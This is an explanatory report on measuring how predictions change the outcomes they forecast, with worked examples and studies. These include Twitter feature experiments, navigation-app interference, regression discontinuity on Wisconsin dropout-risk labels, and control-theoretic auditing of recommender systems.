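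Suppose 95% of users keep the personalised timeline and spend 30 minutes a day on it, but would spend 29 minutes without it. The other 5% turn it off and spend 40 minutes a day. The treatment group then averages 30.5 minutes and the control group 29.55. Dividing the difference of 0.95 by the 95% who kept the feature gives its correct effect on them, a gain of one minute. Comparing those who kept it with those who turned it off gives a loss of ten minutes.

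The real comparisons failed in the same way. The experiments showed that personalised notifications and timelines increased the time people spent on Twitter, but the comparisons based on users' choices implied that all three features reduced it. The comparisons correctly showed that the quality filter reduced how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them, but overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

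Statistical adjustment did not solve the problem. Milli and colleagues tried a simple difference in averages, matching on three characteristics, and two methods that adjusted for twelve, including account age and the numbers of tweets and followers. All four methods gave the wrong sign for the same three features. A standard check showed that weighting had made the two groups similar on almost all twelve characteristics, so the check would not have alerted an analyst to these errors.

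People who turn off a feature may be heavy users who like to adjust their settings, or they may be the minority who enjoy the platform more without it. Milli and colleagues could not tell which. They call the underlying problem a Catch-22. Platforms give users a choice because nobody has an adequate model of what each user wants, but correcting for that choice requires such a model. Methods that use a cutoff or an outside source of variation avoid this problem.

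A predictor should therefore be wary of comparing people who chose to see its forecasts with people who did not. Drivers who turn on traffic alerts may have unusually bad commutes, so they could spend longer in traffic than other drivers even if the alerts save them time. The Twitter results cover four features of one platform, so they do not show that such comparisons always fail. Milli and colleagues note that in some areas of medicine, studies without randomisation have closely matched randomised trials.

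### Rerouting one driver and rerouting everyone

Randomised experiments also depend on assumptions, as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out. The most important one here is no interference, which means that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome. An experiment on a navigation app can be badly misleading when this assumption fails.

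Suppose 1,000 drivers use a main road that takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. A side road takes 20 minutes when empty and slows down at the same rate. With everyone on the main road, the trip takes 30 minutes. An app predicts a jam there, and drivers who see the prediction switch to the side road. If only one driver sees it, that driver saves about 10 minutes, but if everyone does, the side road takes 40 minutes and every trip is 10 minutes longer than before.

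| Drivers who see the prediction, chosen at random | Time on main road | Time on side road | Apparent effect of the prediction | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 20.2 | 9.6 minutes faster | 29.7 |
| 500 | 20 | 30 | 10 minutes slower | 25 |
| 1,000 | – | 40 | – | 40 |

A test on 10 drivers suggests that the company should release the prediction to everyone, which would be a mistake. A test on 500 suggests that the prediction is harmful, although it shortened the average trip by five minutes and left nobody worse off than before. Randomisation worked properly in both tests, but the comparison group's trips were different from what they would have been without the app, because the diverted drivers had reduced traffic on their road.

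In their work on outcome performativity, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. For a person i with features x, interference means that in general

E[Y_i | X_i = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Y_i | X_i = x, do(Ŷ_i = f_new(x))].

The left side is the expected outcome if the predictor deploys a new model for everyone. The right side is the expected outcome if it changes only this person's prediction to the new model's prediction. For a driver who would see a jam warning only under the new model, the left side is 40 minutes and the right side is 20. Without interference the two sides are equal, so the bank could forecast a new model's consequences by putting each new score into M and averaging. With interference, that forecast can be wrong even if the bank has perfectly measured the effect of changing one score.

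Twitter's timeline experiment has this problem. When the company introduced the personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) warns that this experiment violates the no-interference assumption, so it cannot give an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Users in the control group still saw posts by people with personalised timelines, and personalisation may have affected what those people posted. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its personalised ranking, which is another way the groups were not independent.

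One remedy is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with each other. If the navigation company had twenty similar cities, it could show the prediction to every driver in ten of them and to no one in the other ten. It would then be comparing 40 minutes with 30, which is the right comparison for a full release. But the precision of the estimate would depend mainly on the number of cities, so the estimate might be imprecise even with a million drivers.

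### When neighbours receive similar predictions

People often resemble their friends and neighbours, so a model that scores people by their features tends to give neighbours similar scores. This similarity can help an outcome model capture the effects of interference without data on who influences whom.

Suppose, as before, that each extra point on a borrower's own score makes the borrower fall behind by 0.3. Each extra point on the neighbours' average score adds another 0.2, because neighbours who pay more interest have less money to lend when someone is short. Suppose also that neighbours always have the same score, and that the bank's records vary enough to separate the effect of the scores from that of the borrowers' features. An outcome model that does not include neighbours' scores will then estimate an effect of 0.5 per point, which is correct for a new model that raises everyone's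 score in a neighbourhood by one point. An experiment that randomised each borrower's score separately would estimate 0.3, leaving out the 0.2 that comes from neighbours' scores.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues see this as an advantage of learning from records over models that consider each person alone. But the figure of 0.5 is wrong for a bank that wants to change one borrower's score. It can also mislead if the new model separates neighbours who used to be scored alike. For example, if the new model raises half the scores in each large neighbourhood by one point, borrowers with raised scores fall behind by 0.4 and their neighbours by 0.1, whereas the outcome model predicts 0.5 and zero. Its predictions are wrong for every borrower, but their average is still correct because the effects in this example add up. If the effects did not add up, as on the roads, even the average could be wrong.

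### When the test group and the population react differently

Even without interference, the people in a trial may react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much accuracy a model can lose when it moves from a sample to a whole population and both may react to its predictions. In their example, a company tests a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

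In the worst case, predictions make themselves come true in the sample but fail in the population. Suppose the app predicts that 70% of drivers will take a bridge. Drivers in San Francisco trust the app, and 70% of them take the bridge. After the release, other drivers avoid the predicted jam, and only 30% take the bridge. Retraining on the San Francisco data would not reveal the problem, because those data match the forecast.

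Rodemann and colleagues calculate how large the gap in accuracy could be without assuming any particular kind of reaction, though they require the reaction to vary smoothly with the model and the data, and the loss function to be well behaved. They consider every way the data could shift within a certain distance. The largest possible gap combines the shift that makes the model look best on the sample with the shift that makes it perform worst on the population.

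The distance depends on how many people react. If m of the n people in the sample change after seeing the predictions, the share of the population that would react is, with probability of about 1 − δ, less than

m/n + q√[(m/n)(1 − m/n)/n],

where q is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This formula treats the sample as a random draw from the population. Drivers from a single city are not such a draw unless they resemble drivers elsewhere, so a test on randomly chosen drivers across the Bay Area would fit the theory better.

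To illustrate the size of these guarantees, Rodemann and colleagues used records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the recorded features of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed. Under the paper's bound, there is a 95% probability that a model retrained on the changed data has an average loss on the original population at most 0.3 higher than its loss on the sample. Random sampling accounts for only 0.01 of this, and the changes in the data account for the other 0.29. The guarantee is loose, because giving every job seeker a 50% chance of staying unemployed would produce a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. The records contain no past predictions, so nobody knows whether predictions caused any of the changes.

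In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated an employment agency that trains the job seekers with the highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone who received training found work, and varied the share trained from 1% to 50%. The more people the agency trained, the weaker the guarantee on the model's accuracy became. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The simulation shows that the worst-case error rises, but it doesn't show that the model's actual error does. The guarantee also doesn't measure how many people the training helped.

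They advise using the model fitted before anyone reacted, which has the tightest guarantee, and using later rounds of data to estimate how many people will react after release. That estimate is reliable only if people react as often after release as they did in the trial, and with interference they may not. Drivers who follow the app onto a jammed side road may stop trusting it, whereas the ten drivers in a small trial would have had no reason to.

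## Finding the effect when predictions follow a fixed rule

A lender or school that cannot randomise its predictions has records with only one prediction for each set of features. These records can determine M only when combined with an assumption about how features affect outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is possible for scoring formulas that are more complicated than the features' own effect on the outcome, and for predictions that take only a few values, such as risk labels.

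These results are consistent with the proof that M is not identifiable under a fixed formula, because that proof applies when M can take any form. The right assumption about M's form can rule out every other function that fits the records equally well. The conclusion then depends on that assumption, which the records usually cannot confirm.

### When the formula is more complicated than the outcome

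Take the earlier bank, where x measures a borrower's debts and outcomes follow Y = 0.5x + 0.3ŷ plus random variation. When the bank gave everyone a score equal to x, the average outcome was 0.8x, and nothing in the files showed how much of the 0.8 came from the scores. Suppose the bank had used a curved formula instead, f(x) = x + 0.2x². The average outcome would then be

0.5x + 0.3(x + 0.2x²) = 0.8x + 0.06x².

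If the bank assumes that debts affect the outcome linearly, the x² term in the outcomes must come from the scores. The scores contain 0.2x² and the outcomes contain 0.06x², so each point of score adds 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 to the outcome. The scores therefore account for 0.3x of the linear part, which leaves 0.5x for the debts. The bank has recovered both weights, even though borrowers with the same debts always had the same score. A model that predicts 0.8x + 0.06x² from debts alone also fits the files, but its x² term violates the assumption.

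Proposition 5 generalises this. Let G be the set of forms that the features' own effect might take, such as all straight lines, and suppose that adding or rescaling members of G always produces another member. Assume that the average outcome is g₁(x) + αŷ, with g₁ in G. If the deployed formula f is not itself in G, then M is identifiable. To see why, suppose that some other pair, g₁′ and α′, also fits the records. Then g₁(x) + αf(x) = g₁′(x) + α′f(x) for every x, and rearranging gives

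(α′ − α) f(x) = g₁(x) − g₁′(x).

The right side belongs to G. If α′ differed from α, dividing by the difference would put f in G, which contradicts the assumption that f is outside G. So α′ = α and g₁′ = g₁. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call a formula f that is outside G overparameterised relative to G. They extend the result to scores with a nonlinear effect, as long as that effect, as a function of the features, is too complicated to belong to G.

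A small error in the bank's assumption about debts can cause a large error in its estimate. Suppose the direct effect of debts is slightly curved, with an extra 0.02x² that the bank does not know about. The outcomes in the files then follow 0.8x + 0.08x². The bank still assumes a straight line, so it calculates 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, which overstates the effect of its scores by a third. Its outcome model still fits the files perfectly, so the bank cannot detect the mistake from them.

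The bank also cannot protect itself by adding an x² term to the outcome model. Any weight b on the score would then fit, provided the weight on x is 0.8 − b and the weight on x² is 0.08 − 0.2b. In ordinary forecasting, analysts who are unsure of a curve's shape can allow for more shapes, but doing so here would remove the only restriction that made the effect identifiable.

The error in the estimate is the curvature the bank overlooked divided by the curvature of its formula, here 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If the formula's squared term had been only 0.02x², the same oversight would have shifted the estimate by 1, more than three times the true effect. The estimate is therefore more reliable when the formula is strongly curved. Even a wrong estimate can give better forecasts than no estimate. If the bank switched to f(x) = 0.5x, a borrower with x = 2 would fall behind by 1.38 on average. The faulty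 outcome model forecasts 1.2, while a model that ignores the scores forecasts 1.92.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think the condition will often hold, because modern models tend to be very complex and there is no reason for the effect of features to resemble the effect of predictions. But a bank fits its formula to past outcomes, so if the formula contains an x² term, the most likely reason is that the relationship between debts and defaults really was curved. That would be evidence of a curved direct effect, which the assumption excludes. The assumption is easier to believe when the extra complexity has nothing to do with borrowers, such as accidental bumps left by a small training sample.

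### People on either side of a cut-off

Many predictions reach people as labels, and a tiny difference in features can change the label. Suppose the bank labels borrowers high risk (ŷ = 1) if x is at least 1 and low risk (ŷ = 0) otherwise, and outcomes again follow Y = 0.5x + 0.3ŷ. Borrowers with x = 0.99 fall behind by 0.495 on average, and those with x = 1.01 by 0.805. The difference in their debts accounts for only 0.01 of this 0.31 gap, so the label must account for the other 0.3.

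This method is called regression discontinuity. Let Z be the quantity that the bank compares with the cut-off c. The estimated effect is

τ = lim(z↓c) E[Y | Z = z] − lim(z↑c) E[Y | Z = z],

the average outcome just above the cut-off minus the average just below it. This equals the effect of the label on people at the cut-off if, under either label, average outcomes would change smoothly with Z. Since hardly anyone is exactly at the cut-off, analysts include everyone within a certain distance of it, called the bandwidth. They usually fit one straight line to the people below and another to the people above, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. A wider bandwidth includes more people and so reduces noise, but it also makes it easier to mistake a curve for a jump.

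The smoothness condition can fail if people control which side of the cut-off they land on. If borrowers know the cut-off, the best organised might pay off just enough debt to get below it, and they would repay more reliably under either label. An unusually large number of borrowers just below the cut-off would be a warning sign. The condition also fails if something else that affects repayment changes at the cut-off.

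Even a perfect estimate applies only to people near the cut-off. Suppose the bank wants to move its cut-off from 1 to just above 2. In its files, borrowers with x = 2 fall behind by 1.6, but extending the line 0.5x and adding the jump of 0.3 gives only 1.3. Very heavy debts may do disproportionate harm, contributing 1.3 while the label still adds 0.3. Or the debts may contribute 1.0 and the label 0.6, because people so deep in debt can't keep up with a higher interest rate. The files fit both explanations, since nobody with x = 2 has ever had the low-risk label. If the bank relabelled these borrowers as low risk, they would fall behind by 1.3 under the first explanation and 1.0 under the second.

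Proposition 6 removes the ambiguity by assuming separability, which means the outcome is the sum of a term for the features and a term for the prediction, plus random variation: Y = g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ) + noise, with both functions smooth. The label then has the same effect on everyone, so the bank can rule out the second explanation. Among people who share a label, g₂ is constant, so any change in average outcomes as x changes must come from g₁. The bank can reconstruct g₁ by following these changes across the whole range of x and leaving out the jumps. The jumps give the effect of the label. Together, g₁ and the label's effect determine M for every combination of features and label, including combinations that never occurred. The features must vary continuously. If the bank had recorded debts only as "light" or "heavy", it would have no borrowers just above and just below a cut-off.

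The bank can partly check separability if its cut-off applies to a score built from several features. The people near the cut-off might then include young borrowers with small debts and older ones with large debts. If separability holds, the jump should be the same size in both groups, so unequal jumps would refute the assumption. Equal jumps would make it more plausible but would not test it for people far from the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend these methods for planning small changes to a model, since the more a new model differs from the old one, the more the forecast depends on assumptions.

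### Chance errors in the features

The usual analysis of labels near a cut-off relies on smoothness, not random assignment, although researchers often describe those labels as if they were randomly assigned. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use the randomness that measurement error often provides. A student's test result depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. Even if a school uses a fixed formula to turn the result into a prediction, two equally able students can receive different predictions by chance.

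Let U be the true quantity, such as ability, and let Z be the measurement, which equals U plus an error. The analyst must know the error's distribution. Among people with the same U, the error must also be unrelated to how they would fare under either label. A family crisis would break this condition if it both lowered a student's test score and made graduation less likely.

The analyst cannot compare people with the same U because nobody observes it. People measured just above the cut-off also have a slightly higher U on average than people measured just below. Eckles and colleagues therefore give each person a weight based on their measurement. They choose the weights so that, for each possible value of U, people on the two sides of the cut-off receive about the same weight on average. They can calculate this balance without observing U because they know the distribution of the measurement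 error. The weighted groups then have about the same mix of U, so the difference in their outcomes reflects the treatment.

Their example uses data that Bor and colleagues published in 2017 on 11,306 South African patients diagnosed with HIV. Under the guidelines of the time, patients began antiretroviral therapy immediately if their count of CD4 immune cells was below 350 per microlitre. Regression discontinuity with straight lines gave an estimate that immediate therapy made patients 16 percentage points more likely to be in medical care a year later, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 25.

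Eckles and colleagues estimated the noise in the counts from repeated measurements of 553 other people. The standard deviation of the error was 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, so a true count of 350 would produce a reading between about 290 and 420 roughly two-thirds of the time. Their method then gave an increase of 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. The interval is wider because the method does not assume that outcomes change smoothly with the measured count. It relies instead on an error that other researchers had measured.

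The cut-off in this example applied to a blood count rather than a forecast, but a hospital could use the same method for a risk score if it knew how noisy the score's inputs were. Measurement error also helps in estimating effects for people away from the cut-off, because it moves the measurements of people with a range of true values across it. Eckles and colleagues can therefore estimate the effect of realistic changes to the rule. A standard outcome model cannot use this variation because it has no way to account for the error distribution.

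### Real features, simulated responses

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on Census records from California, with features such as age, occupation and education. They fitted a model to predict income and then simulated how people would respond to its predictions. In the main simulations, each outcome was a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. They trained outcome models on 200,000 of these records, with and without the prediction as an input. They then simulated replacing the income model with a very different one, trained on randomly shuffled incomes, and tested the outcome models on the resulting outcomes. They ran each simulation ten times with different random seeds.

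| How the original model made its predictions | Result of adding the prediction as an input |
|---|---|
| Fixed linear formula | Larger errors |
| Linear formula plus random noise | Errors as low as if trained on the new model's data |
| Fixed formula that also used squares and products of features | Errors as low as if trained on the new model's data |
| Linear formula rounded to four values | Errors as low as if trained on the new model's data |

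The failure in the first row follows from the algebra. Write b(x) for the features' own contribution to the outcome. The original model had learned to predict almost exactly b(x), so in the training records the average outcome was about (1 + α)ŷ, and the outcome model put all its weight on the prediction. When a new model issues ŷ_new, the average error is

(1 + α)ŷ_new − [b(x) + αŷ_new] = ŷ_new − b(x).

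The outcome model's error does not depend on α, so it is the same even if predictions have no effect. A model that does not use the recorded prediction forecasts (1 + α)b(x), with an error of α[b(x) − ŷ_new]. If α = 0.3, adding the recorded prediction therefore makes the error more than three times as large.

In another simulation, a neural network with three hidden units generated the features' own effect on the outcome. Adding the prediction as an input reduced errors once the deployed network had more than three hidden units, which is consistent with Proposition 5. With only 5,000 records, errors grew and varied more between runs as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's.

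Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also tested outcome models of the wrong form on two Census datasets and one credit dataset. They set each person's outcome to the prediction with probability p and otherwise left it unchanged. Adding the prediction as an input improved accuracy except when p was very small and the deployed model was accurate. In that case, the outcome model overstated the predictions' influence, because most of the match between predictions and outcomes came from good forecasting.

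However, separability holds in all of these simulations. Even in the last set, the average outcome is the sum of two terms, p times the prediction and (1 − p) times the original value. None of the simulations tests what happens when a prediction affects some people more than others.

More importantly, no one in these datasets was responding to a prediction. The researchers wrote the response formulas themselves, so the simulations show that the methods work when their conditions hold, but not how often the conditions hold in practice. In the third row of the table, for example, the deployed model's squared terms came from fitting real incomes, which probably do curve with age, but the simulated direct effect was linear because the researchers made it linear. If the outcome had been the same people's real incomes, the direct effect would probably have included that curve, and the condition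 would have failed.

### A field test in Wisconsin schools

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of real predictions, the risk labels that Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave students. The system estimated each student's probability of graduating on time from more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, family income, race and statistics about the student's school. Each year, the state's education department retrained the models on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes. High-school counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new ninth-graders needed attention. The department recommended, but did not require, that they start with students labelled high risk.

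The department set the labels by comparing each score with a threshold of 0.785, after allowing for a margin of error close to 0.03 for most students. Perdomo and colleagues had data on about 215,000 eighth-graders in four successive year groups, the last due to graduate in 2021.

| Label | Rule | Typical scores | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Score plus margin is below 0.785 | Below 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |
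| Moderate risk | 0.785 lies within the margin | 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Score minus margin is above 0.785 | Above 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The graduation rates in the last column mix any effect of the labels with the risk behind them. To separate the two, Perdomo and colleagues compared students close to the point where the label changed. Let u be a student's score plus the margin, and let H be 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. Using only students with u within 0.01 of the threshold, they fitted

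Y = a + τH + b(u − 0.785) + dH(u − 0.785),

where Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise. The terms with b and d allow a separate slope on each side, and τ is the jump at the threshold.

The estimated effect of a high-risk label, compared with a moderate one, was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating on time (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate label compared with a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of about five points would matter a great deal, because it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

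The design passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. Perdomo and colleagues say that their conclusions are not sensitive to the bandwidth, and the interval for the high-risk label included zero at all three bandwidths they tried. But the estimate fell from 5.7 points with half the bandwidth to 2.4 with double. The estimate was about zero for girls, 1.8 points for non-white students and 2.8 for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Separability would require the same jump in every group, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether it holds.

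They add that a 75% confidence interval for the high-risk label's effect runs from about 0.8 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero. This is weak evidence, because such an interval would exclude zero a quarter of the time even if the label had no effect.

The uncertainty is large because few students were close to the threshold. The main estimate uses 1,888 of the 215,000 students, and its standard error is about 3.5 points. With a study of this size, the true effect would have to be almost 10 points to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true effect were 4.8 points, more than 70% of such studies would not find a statistically significant effect.

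Perdomo and colleagues also tried the approach of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on all the students. They trained one model to predict graduation from the features alone and another to predict it from the features plus the system's scores and labels. Because the department retrained its models every year, students with similar features could have received different scores in different years. If the scores affected graduation, including them should have improved the predictions, but both models had a squared error of 0.052.

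This test could hardly have detected an effect of five points. Even if a coin flip had decided every student's label, knowing the label would have reduced the squared error by only 0.05² × 0.25, or about 0.0006. That is smaller than the margin of uncertainty in each model's error, whose confidence interval extended 0.002 in either direction. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the scores may not have varied enough between years for the test to work.

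### What the missing records leave open

The Wisconsin result does not show that the labels had no effect. Even a precise estimate of zero would have been hard to interpret because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes, nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the labels.

Some schools may never have looked at the labels. About two-thirds of districts logged on to the system in a typical year, and Perdomo and colleagues limited their main analysis to districts that did so every year for which they had data. But the login records begin in 2018, after all four groups of students had entered high school, so they do not show whether counsellors looked at the labels when these students arrived. Schools that logged on also may not have acted on what they saw.

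Other schools may have helped students on both sides of the threshold. Staff could see the scores as well as the labels, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page says schools could set their own thresholds. A school that helped everyone with a score below 0.80 would have treated students at 0.754 and 0.756 alike, although the first was labeled high risk and the second moderate. Graduation rates would not jump between them, even if the help was very effective and the school would never have offered it without the scores. The cut-off design compares students with nearly the same score, so it measures the effect of the label but misses any effect of the score itself.

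It is also possible that labelled students got extra help that did not work, or that harm from the label offset the benefit. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) reports that some students found the labels stigmatising and that educators had not been properly trained to respond to them. The labels may also have helped students with much lower scores, whom the cut-off design leaves out.

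Records of which students each school offered help would have narrowed the possible explanations. If offers had jumped at the threshold but graduation had not, the help itself would probably have been the problem. If neither had jumped, the labels near the threshold would have made little practical difference, and the comparison could not show whether the help worked.

An experiment on whole schools avoids part of this difficulty because it measures the effect of any help the system prompts, whichever students receive it. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 US Department of Education trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students across three Midwestern states. Half of the schools, chosen at random, received an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absenteeism was slightly lower in those schools, but there was no difference in suspensions or in the share of students with low grades.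 The schools had trouble implementing the system, and a year was too short to measure its effect on graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues also draw a conclusion that extends beyond students near the threshold. They trained a model using only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Of the 11% of students this model rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the same-sized group chosen by a model that also used facts about each student. They argue that if the effect of help is anywhere in their estimated range, helping either group would do about as much good, so the state could direct resources to struggling schools without scoring individuals. This assumes that help would work about equally well for both groups, most of whom were probably well below the threshold. That is plausible, but the cut-off comparison provides no evidence for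 it.

In September 2023, García Mathewson reported that the department was studying its early-warning systems and considering changes. The department stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023 and told districts to rely on local data. In August 2026, its website still said it was evaluating the system's future. Since the study's data end, five more groups of students who were in eighth grade while the system was running have reached graduation age. If they are similar in size to the first four, adding them would reduce the standard error from about 3.5 points to 2.3, but it would still not show what the schools did.

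## Using records of repeated interaction over time

A video site recommends videos to the same viewer week after week, partly based on what the viewer has already watched. Even if a fixed rule chooses every recommendation, two people who watched the same amount this week can get different recommendations because their earlier weeks differed. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows how an auditor with no control over the platform could use such differences to measure the effect of the recommendations. The paper borrows from control theory, treating the platform as a controller that repeatedly measures and adjusts its users' behaviour, much as a thermostat measures and adjusts the temperature of a room.

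### A platform that reacts to its users

Let x_t be the time a viewer spends on cooking videos in week t. Let u_t be the number of cooking videos the platform then recommends, based on its forecast of what the viewer will watch. Both are relative to their usual levels, so they can be negative. The model is

x_t = g₁(x_{t−1}) + g₂(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}).

The function g₁ represents habit, g₂ represents the effect of recommendations, and ξ_t is an outside shock, such as a news event or a new trend. The function h is the platform's reaction to the latest viewing, and r is what the platform carries over from its previous recommendations, which keeps it from overreacting to a single week. All of these can involve several genres at once, and x can include business figures such as revenue.

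The model assumes that M is separable over one week, with M(x, u) = g₁(x) + g₂(u). The performative effect of recommending u rather than u′ is therefore g₂(u) − g₂(u′).

Events before last week affect this week's viewing only through last week's viewing and recommendations, so an auditor can compare people who watched the same amount last week but received different recommendations. If the recommendation rule is fixed, only the shocks can produce people who match in this way.

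### Why it takes two shocks

Suppose that in truth

x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + 0.3u_{t−1} + ξ_t and u_t = 0.8x_t + 0.5u_{t−1},

and that everyone starts at zero. One viewer gets interested in cooking in week 1, with a shock of 1. Another gets interested in week 2, with a shock of 0.74. Neither has any other shock.

| Viewer | Viewing in week 2 | Recommendations after week 2 | Viewing in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
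| Interested since week 1 | 0.74 | 0.992 | 0.6676 |
| Interested since week 2 | 0.74 | 0.592 | 0.5476 |

The two viewers watch the same amount in week 2, but the platform recommends more cooking videos to the first viewer because it carries half of that viewer's week-1 recommendations over. The gap in recommendations is 0.4 and the gap in later viewing is 0.12, so each extra unit of recommendations adds 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 to later viewing.

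If the only shocks had come in week 1, every viewer's recommendations after week 2 would have been about 1.34 times their viewing, so any two people with the same viewing would have had the same recommendations. The same would have been true if the only shocks had come in week 2, except that the ratio would have been 0.8. The auditor therefore needs shocks in both weeks, and they must vary independently across viewers.

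Cheng and colleagues prove that two successive shocks are enough even when the four functions are curved and unknown. Each shock must be able to take any value, and the platform must be responsive, which roughly means that changes in viewing can push the carried-over part of its recommendations to any level. Someone who knows how the platform works could check whether it is responsive. But real shocks have a limited range, so the auditor would learn only about levels of recommendation that viewers with similar habits had received.

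The 2024 paper states that identification fails for some systems when there are fewer than two shocks. In the preprint, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) made the stronger claim that for every system of this kind, some distribution of starting points makes the effect unidentifiable.

### Estimating the effect with two regressions

The comparison above used only weeks 2 and 3. If the auditor also has the records from week 1 and every relationship is linear, a shock in week 1 alone can be enough to identify the effect of recommendations. The four coefficients are A = 0.5 for habit, B = 0.3 for the effect of recommendations, C = 0.8 for the platform's reaction and D = 0.5 for what the platform carries over.

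Cheng and colleagues' two-stage regression begins with week 1. Regressing u₁ on x₁ gives C = 0.8. Regressing x₂ on x₁ gives A + BC = 0.74, which combines habit with the effect of the recommendations that the habit attracted. The auditor then uses these two numbers to remove whatever week-2 viewing accounts for. For a viewer with a first shock of 1 and no third shock,

u₂ − 0.8x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ − 0.74x₂ = 0.12,

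whatever the second shock was. Regressing the second remainder on the first across many viewers gives B = 0.12/0.4 = 0.3.

The remainder of 0.4 is Du₁, the part of the recommendations that the platform carried over from week 1. The second remainder is B times the first because x₃ = Ax₂ + Bu₂, and subtracting (A + BC)x₂ from both sides leaves B(u₂ − Cx₂) on the right. Starting from zero simplifies the arithmetic but isn't necessary. If earlier history makes the first regression give c instead of C, the regression of x₂ on x₁ gives A + Bc, and the ratio of the remainders is still B.

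Longer records help further when the platform has several actions. Suppose it chooses how many cooking videos and how many travel videos to recommend, but reacts only to cooking. A surge in cooking then changes the carried-over recommendations in one fixed mix, and the auditor can measure the effect of the mix but not of each kind of video. If the platform's carry-over rule changes the mix by the following week, an extra week of records can separate them. With A, B, C and D now matrices and K past weeks on record, the condition is that

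[DC, D²C, …, D^{K−1}C]

has full row rank, meaning that the successive mixes together cover every possible combination of recommendations. In a simulation in the preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave a platform 100 actions but let it react to only 80 independent combinations of behaviour. One week of viewing, recommendations and later viewing was not enough to identify the effect after two shocks, but it was after three.

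### A platform with no memory

If D = 0, the platform carries nothing over and u₂ is exactly 0.8x₂. Both remainders are then zero, so their ratio is undefined. As with the bank's fixed formula, the records can't separate A from B, because they fit any pair for which A + 0.8B = 0.74. Longer records don't help, because recommendations are 0.8 times current viewing every week.

Control engineers knew of this problem long before platforms existed. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) give almost the same example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, for an industrial process whose regulator reacts only to current output. They point out that knowing the regulator's setting, here 0.8, does not help.

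A very small D is nearly as bad. With 10,000 viewers, first and second shocks of equal size, and no third shock, Cheng and colleagues' error formula gives a standard error for B of about 0.02 when D = 0.5 and about 0.19, nearly two-thirds of the effect, when D = 0.05.

Whether a platform has enough memory depends on how it updates its model. Cheng and colleagues describe a system that adjusts the number of ads it shows a user towards the number the user's clicks would justify. The method can work if the system moves only part of the way at each update, because some of the previous number then carries over. If it moves all the way, nothing carries over, so D = 0 and the method fails. An operator whose recommender chooses partly at random has an easier option. It can use the logged alternatives that Athey and colleagues propose, which don't require outside shocks.

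### Avocado prices

In a test on real data, Cheng and colleagues used sales records from the US Southeast and Great Lakes regions between 2015 and 2018 to estimate how avocado prices affect demand. Price took the place of the platform's action, and the number of avocados sold that of viewing. They classified both prices and past demand as high or low, then compared sales after high and low prices among periods with the same level of recent demand.

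Adjusting for one past period, they estimated that average log sales were 14.95 after a high price and 15.11 after a low one, so sales were about 15% lower after a high price. They then adjusted for more past periods. Each extra period doubles the number of possible histories, and some histories appeared in the data with only one of the two prices, so the comparison is undefined for them.

| Past periods adjusted for | Histories that occurred | Undefined share, high price | Undefined share, low price |
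|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 31 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 89 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 145 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

The shares measure probability mass, so with seven past periods, 15.1% of the records had a history that never occurred with a high price. This supports the overlap argument that an auditor who can assume short memory needs far fewer kinds of comparison. The estimates with one and three past periods were almost identical, which is mild evidence that older demand made little difference here.

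The study provides no evidence about the effect of a prediction algorithm, because no algorithm in it issued predictions to anyone. The true effect of price was also unknown, so nobody could check whether 15% was right. The model also relates sales to the previous period's price, although shoppers pay the current price.

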